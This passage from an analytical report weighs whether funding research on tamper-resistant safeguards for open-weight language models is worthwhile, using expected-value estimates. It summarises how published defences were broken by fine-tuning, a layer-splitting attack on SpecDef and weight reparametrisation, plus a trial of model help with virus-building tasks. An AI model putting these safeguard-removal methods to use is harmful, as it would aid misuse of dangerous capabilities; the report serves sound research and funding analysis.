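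The testing has also depended on outside money, some of it from AI companies. OpenAI grants helped support the two lead researchers of the durability study, and Henderson had a grant from a research centre at Georgetown University. The Center for AI Safety provided the computing for TamperBench, as it had for much of the work on TAR. Coefficient Giving supported three of the TamperBench researchers, and Canadian and German public funders also contributed.

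### What the defenders reply, and what has held up

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim after the retest but still conclude that progress on tamper resistance is possible. They patched TAR against one kind of attack, which gives this conclusion some support. However, a developer has to find each weakness before release, while attackers can keep looking for years afterwards.

Qi and colleagues concede that the defences may still make attacks harder in some situations, and that protection against accidental damage would be progress even if it did nothing against a deliberate attacker. CRL's result on harmless fine-tuning is a small example of such protection. A defence of this kind could be worth having, as long as its inventors do not present it as protection against people who want to build weapons.

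No defence has passed a thorough test at full strength when researchers other than its developers ran the test. TAR did fairly well when Che and colleagues attacked it, but failed against the attacks repeated in the durability study. Booster resisted one weak attack on one model.

Filtering the training data remains the most promising exception, but outsiders have tested it least. O'Brien and colleagues got their 10,000-step result on models they had trained themselves. Neither the durability study nor TamperBench included attacks on a model that had never learned the hazardous material, although Hossain and colleagues say others could use their software to attack one.

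## Whether the results justify more funding

Outsiders have broken nearly every tamper-resistance defence they tested thoroughly, so new work in the field is unlikely to succeed. It can still be worth funding if the grant is small and the harm it might prevent is very large. The decision depends on how likely success is and how much it would change.

### A simple estimate

A grant is worth making if

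*p* × *a* × *d* × *H* > cost of the grant

- *p* is the chance that the grant produces a usable method that would not otherwise exist.
- *a* is the share of relevant models whose developers adopt it.
- *d* is the share of harm that the method then prevents.
- *H* is the harm to expect from misuse if nobody protects the models.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder spends $10 million on research with a 5% chance of producing a usable method. If it succeeds, the developers of 20% of the relevant models adopt the method, and it prevents 10% of the harm those models would cause. The expected harm from all the relevant models is $20 billion, which could mean a 0.2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected benefit of the research is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $20 billion, or $20 million, which is twice the cost.

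The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other three alone. The ranges are invented too.

| Factor | Pessimistic value | Benefit | Optimistic value | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1% | $4 million | 20% | $80 million |
| *a* | 2% | $2 million | 60% | $60 million |
| *d* | 1% | $2 million | 50% | $100 million |
| *H* | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million | $200 billion | $200 million |

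Any one of the pessimistic values would make the grant a loss. *H* changes the answer most, because its range is the widest. The benefit is $1,000 with all four pessimistic values and $12 billion with all four optimistic ones, so the estimate is no use as a forecast. It does help a funder decide which evidence to look for.

*H* matters less in a choice between two ways of preventing the same harm. If one grant would pay for tamper resistance and another for faster vaccines, doubling the expected harm from an engineered disease doubles the value of both. The choice then depends on the other factors, of which *d* has the widest range.

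The formula leaves out what developers and users lose by adopting a tamper-resistance method, and this omission favors tamper resistance. If a method damaged models as badly as TAR did, that loss could exceed the benefit, though developers would probably refuse to use it.

### The price of an attack

Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. Attacking more resistant models doesn't cost much more, since even the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models would have cost about $100. A defence that made this attack a thousand times more expensive would raise its cost to about $100,000. That would stop most individuals, but not an attacker with the budget of millions of dollars that OpenAI's researchers assumed when they attacked gpt-oss.

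Most people who want an altered model also don't have to break the safeguard themselves, because someone else can do it and share the result. Suppose each skilled person who tries has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard and posting the altered copy. If 100 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 1,000 try, it is above 99.99%. A safeguard that defeats 99 skilled attackers in 100 may therefore last only a few weeks after the model is released, and *d* depends on the most skilled person willing to share.

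Supporters of the research can reply that hazardous data is harder to get than computing time. This reply applies only to models that lack the hazardous knowledge, such as those trained on filtered data, because removing refusals takes just a few examples of compliance. For filtered models, it also weakens the argument about sharing modified models. Many people strip refusals as a hobby or to avoid being lectured. Someone who collects material on dangerous pathogens and trains a model on it has a much narrower purpose, and may not want to advertise the result.

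Hosting platforms can also take down altered copies, but they struggle to do this reliably. Casper and colleagues note that testing thousands of models under attack would take a great deal of computing. Removal makes altered models harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

A safeguard is most likely to deter unskilled users. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) expect that even a defence that took a substantial training budget to overcome would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted to build weapons. Unskilled people may cause much of the harm from scams and fake images, so deterring them has some value. But they are also the most likely to rely on a copy of the model from which someone else has removed the safeguard, so the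 deterrence lasts only until such a copy is shared.

A value of 10% for *d* therefore looks generous for safeguards that protect refusals, but it is easier to defend for models that never learned a specialised subject.

### Developers who would not adopt it

None of the ten leading open-weight developers that Casper and colleagues reviewed reported any tamper-resistant training. At least four of the ten are Chinese, and Western charities and regulators have little influence over them. Safety practices also differ widely among Western companies. *Beyond the Binary* reported in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. *Beyond the Binary* also points out that one company can freely publish a model that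 another would consider too dangerous to release.

Multiplying by *a* assumes that each extra developer adds the same benefit. This is too optimistic, because attackers can switch to an unprotected model. If two of three equally good models have the safeguard, *a* is 67% but the benefit is close to zero.

Partial adoption can still delay attackers if the protected models are better than the unprotected ones. Suppose the expected harm of $20 billion is spread evenly over five years, and protecting the leading models delays attackers' access to each new ability by three months. Three months is a twentieth of five years, so the delay would prevent about $1 billion of harm, or 5% of *H*. This assumes that nobody breaks the safeguard during those three months.

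### How much harm is at stake

The best evidence on whether language models help beginners with dangerous biology comes from a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

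Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain the difference (*P* = 0.059). That group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

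So few people finished that the main comparison could not have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

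These figures limit how much a safeguard could achieve against people like the participants. If 132 novices succeed with a model's help and 100 of them would have succeeded anyway, a perfect safeguard prevents 32 of the 132 successes, or 24%. Across the range, the share prevented runs from zero to 57%. The calculation leaves out people who would never have tried without a model to encourage them, and the trial did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice.

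The trial tested closed models that are now more than a year old. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues say 6 to 12 months, based on sources from 2024 and 2025, and Hossain and colleagues say only several months. By all but the longest of these estimates, the best open-weight models now roughly match those in the trial. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about today's open-weight models, and its results are mildly reassuring.

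This evidence is much weaker for the models that new research would protect, because two-year grants awarded now would produce methods for models released in 2028 or later. Hossain and colleagues also note that leading developers have warned that their closed models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and open-weight models could reach the same level several months later.

Nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating this absence as evidence of safety, but the absence is at least some evidence about the models released so far. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed ones. For example, people who want help with a scam can often get it from either kind.

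### The chance of success

In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defences, including RMU, TAR, RepNoise and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. They retrained each model until it scored more than 60% on WMDP-Bio, using several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. At the highest learning rate, an undefended Llama model took about 10 steps. Nine of the defended models took between 20 and 66, and the filtered model took about 126.

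Filtering thus did best again, but 126 steps is far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They retrained their models on scientific papers, whereas this attack seems to have used material from the benchmark itself, which may partly teach a model how to take the test. The filtered model also started at 41%, above the 20% to 34% of the other defended models. At the next lower learning rate, the filtered model had still not reached 60% after 510 steps.

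A rough estimate of the next attempt's chance of success is (past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2). With no successes in ten attempts, that gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. The true chance is probably lower for a method much like the earlier ones, since several of the ten share the same basic idea, and higher for an approach based on a new idea.

Casper and colleagues suggest some approaches that researchers have hardly tried. A developer could apply resistance training for much longer, or during the main training run instead of after it. Researchers could train against a wider variety of attacks. They could also study the inner workings of models that never learned a subject and try to give other models the same structure. Casper and colleagues concede that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

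### What neglect by companies shows

Charitable funders often look for neglected problems, since money is most useful where nobody else would have spent it. Tamper resistance seems to be one of these problems. If there were a 50% chance that a company would have paid for a project anyway, a grant would add only half a project on average, so the same grant is worth twice as much when no company would have paid.

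A lack of other funding does not make the project more likely to work. If its probability of success is 1% instead of 5%, the value of the grant falls by four fifths, which more than cancels the gain from funding neglected work. A company's decision not to invest may even be evidence that the probability is low, because its researchers may have looked at the problem and decided they couldn't solve it.

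Neglect also suggests that developers may be less likely to adopt the results, because the developers who pay little for this research will also decide whether to use a method that a charity has paid for. Charitable funding spares them the research bill, but they still have to accept any loss of performance. The argument for funding neglected research is strongest for projects that are useful even if no developer adopts anything, such as independent tests and studies of what is possible.

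### What theory rules out

Rosati and colleagues studied a broad class of defences that slow harmful training. The largest step training can safely take is roughly 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. If a defender makes *L* enormous, an attacker has to take steps too small to have any effect, because larger ones make the training break down.

They built such a defence, called SpecDef. It greatly amplifies the strongest signals in a few of the model's layers and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay practically the same. With enough amplification, ordinary fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tried. But SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so the medical software firm from the earlier example would have no use for it. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could merge the added layers back into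 the originals.

They then proved that hiding the extra layers better would not solve the problem. An attacker can take a layer that amplifies signals up to *M* times and replace it with *k* layers that each amplify them by the *k*th root of *M*. If *M* is one million and *k* is 3, each new layer amplifies signals only 100 times, and training works again. This makes the model larger, but the size grows only in proportion to *k*.

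In a test on a small model with 360 million parameters, the attack required about four to ten times as many parameters as the defended version, depending on the strength of the defence. Memory use rose from 1.6 gigabytes to as much as 9.3, which a good gaming computer can still handle.

The proof covers only defences that slow training through the size of the weights, under standard assumptions about the rest of the network, so it does not show that every safeguard will fail. Rosati and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a guarantee against determined attackers should consider other approaches, such as special hardware or encryption.

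*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, an October 2026 preprint by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, raises doubts about another hope, that a model must be slow to learn a subject if it contains no information about it. The paper gives a very small counterexample. A model receives a number *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and should answer with the same number. It computes *w* × *x*, and the developer releases it with *w* = 0, so it always answers 0 and its answers contain no information about *x*. Its error is ½(*w* − 1)², and one training step of size 1 changes *w* from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right.

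The missing ability was easy to restore because the input already contained everything the model needed. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology might likewise be close to learning a hazardous part of it.

The researchers also re-examined the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues. A model's weights can be changed without altering its answers, and some versions are quicker to retrain than others. After an inexpensive change of this sort, the filtered model learned its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, though it still did somewhat worse on questions left out of the training. Using the same kind of change to slow the unfiltered model's retraining made it look more resistant than the filtered one.

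The comparison covered three runs of each attack, with fewer than 300 steps per run, so it is too small to settle how well filtering works. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what anyone can certify, and that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Their result still undermines the idea that a filtered model is safe just because the information was left out of its training data.

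### Who supports more funding and who has doubts

*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper written in a day, argues directly for more funding. It concedes that people can remove safeguards, but argues that this is a reason to make removal more expensive. It cites TAR as a method that keeps refusals high after an attack. The corrected TAR results don't support that claim, since the defended model still complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning. The paper's suggestion to measure how much each gain in resistance adds to an attacker's costs holds up better.

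Casper and colleagues offer a more cautious defence, arguing that several imperfect measures can together improve safety substantially. *Beyond the Binary* calls for investment in society's preparedness as well as in safeguards. Thinking Machines supports the research with computing credits.

One commenter on the position paper worried that words like "promising" would make policymakers too optimistic. The commenter thought that pausing AI development might be the best option if robust safeguards prove impractical. The authors agreed that nobody knows whether such safeguards are possible. Another commenter found it strange to expect models to keep obeying their developers' rules when the owners can change the weights and the models can look up dangerous subjects online.

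A grant can do net harm if it leads people to trust a weak safeguard. In the invented estimate, the grant costs $10 million and brings $20 million in benefits, a net gain of $10 million. Suppose it also creates a 1% chance that somebody publishes a dangerous model because of that misplaced trust, and that this adds $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, which cancels the gain. The risk is realistic, as the correction of TAR's original claims shows. Independent tests before release would reduce the risk.

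Gomes questions the whole approach of controlling the model and would put more of the controls into computer chips and institutions. Rosati and colleagues see little promise in trying to slow determined attackers, but they distinguish this security problem from what they call safety, which covers cases where nobody is trying to do harm.

### Choosing among research projects

**Defences added after training** have the weakest case for funding as protection against attackers. Dozens of papers have tried variations on a few ideas, and shared copies keep *d* low even for a method that works fairly well. The case is better for protecting users who accidentally weaken their model's refusals. These users aren't trying to get around the safeguard, so it doesn't have to withstand many inventive attackers, and CRL has already shown a modest benefit with little loss of general ability. But companies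 that sell fine-tuning have some reason to pay for this work themselves, so a grant may add less.

Filtering training data has a better record and a more plausible mechanism, despite the doubts that Rosati and colleagues raise. A funder could start by paying an independent team to attack the existing filtered models more thoroughly, with several kinds of training material and many learning rates. If the models withstand the attacks, the next step would be to test whether filtering still works on larger models, which is expensive. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained cost nearly $50,000 in computing, by the earlier estimate. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text would cost about 100 times as much, or nearly $5 million, which is roughly twice the value of all the identified grants for unlearning. This work makes most sense with a developer that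 already plans a training run and would filter its data if somebody else paid for the filter.

Independent testing is cheap and can save money on defences that would fail. Suppose a funder plans to spend $5 million developing a defence that has a 10% chance of working, and could first pay outsiders $200,000 to attack an early version. If their tests are reliable, there is a 90% chance that they expose a failure and save the $5 million, an expected saving of $4.5 million before the cost of the tests. Hossain and colleagues describe a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, so much testing remains to be done, especially of attacks that merge or prune a model.

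Theoretical work costs even less, since it needs mathematicians more than computers. Rosati and colleagues paid for their February study with Canadian public and charitable money and a computing grant from the Center for AI Safety. Their proof gives other funders a reason to turn down any proposal that relies on slowing training, if it uses the kind of slowdown the proof covers. This kind of negative result is worth more than another broken defence, because somebody might still be able to repair a broken defence. However, a new method may fall outside a proof's assumptions.

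### Other ways to spend the money

A funder that wants to reduce misuse could support **staged release** instead of tamper resistance. In a staged release, a developer gives a growing group of people access to a model before publishing its weights. The developer can watch for dangerous uses and change its plans, including by deciding never to publish the weights. This protection ends once the weights are public.

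Some technical methods would let a developer keep partial control of a model for longer. The developer could release most of the model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and if the hidden part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct it. The developer could also publish the model in an encrypted form that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, such systems can currently handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many.

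**Provenance tools** help people identify a model and trace where it came from. They could help platforms find altered copies, which would make tamper-resistant safeguards more useful. But the tools are immature. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging or compression can erase the hidden marks that identify a model's output, and tracing how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' review reported using staged release or provenance tools, so *a* is as much of a problem for both as it is for tamper resistance.

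Gomes proposes chips that record training runs and limit the computing power available to unapproved ones. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that the system raises civil liberties questions. It would also have trouble catching the attacks discussed here. The attack on the filtered models ran for 17 hours on two processors, so a limit low enough to stop it would also restrict a lot of ordinary work.

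**Defences in society**, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and more secure software, have a clear advantage in the estimate because they don't depend on model developers adopting them. Better disease surveillance, for example, would be useful even if every safeguard failed on the day of release. These defences also help against people who misuse closed models or use no AI at all.

Governments already spend far more on public health and computer security than any AI safety funder could, so a $1 million grant might add very little to that work. The same grant would more than double the roughly $600,000 a year that the three unlearning grants with published amounts provide.
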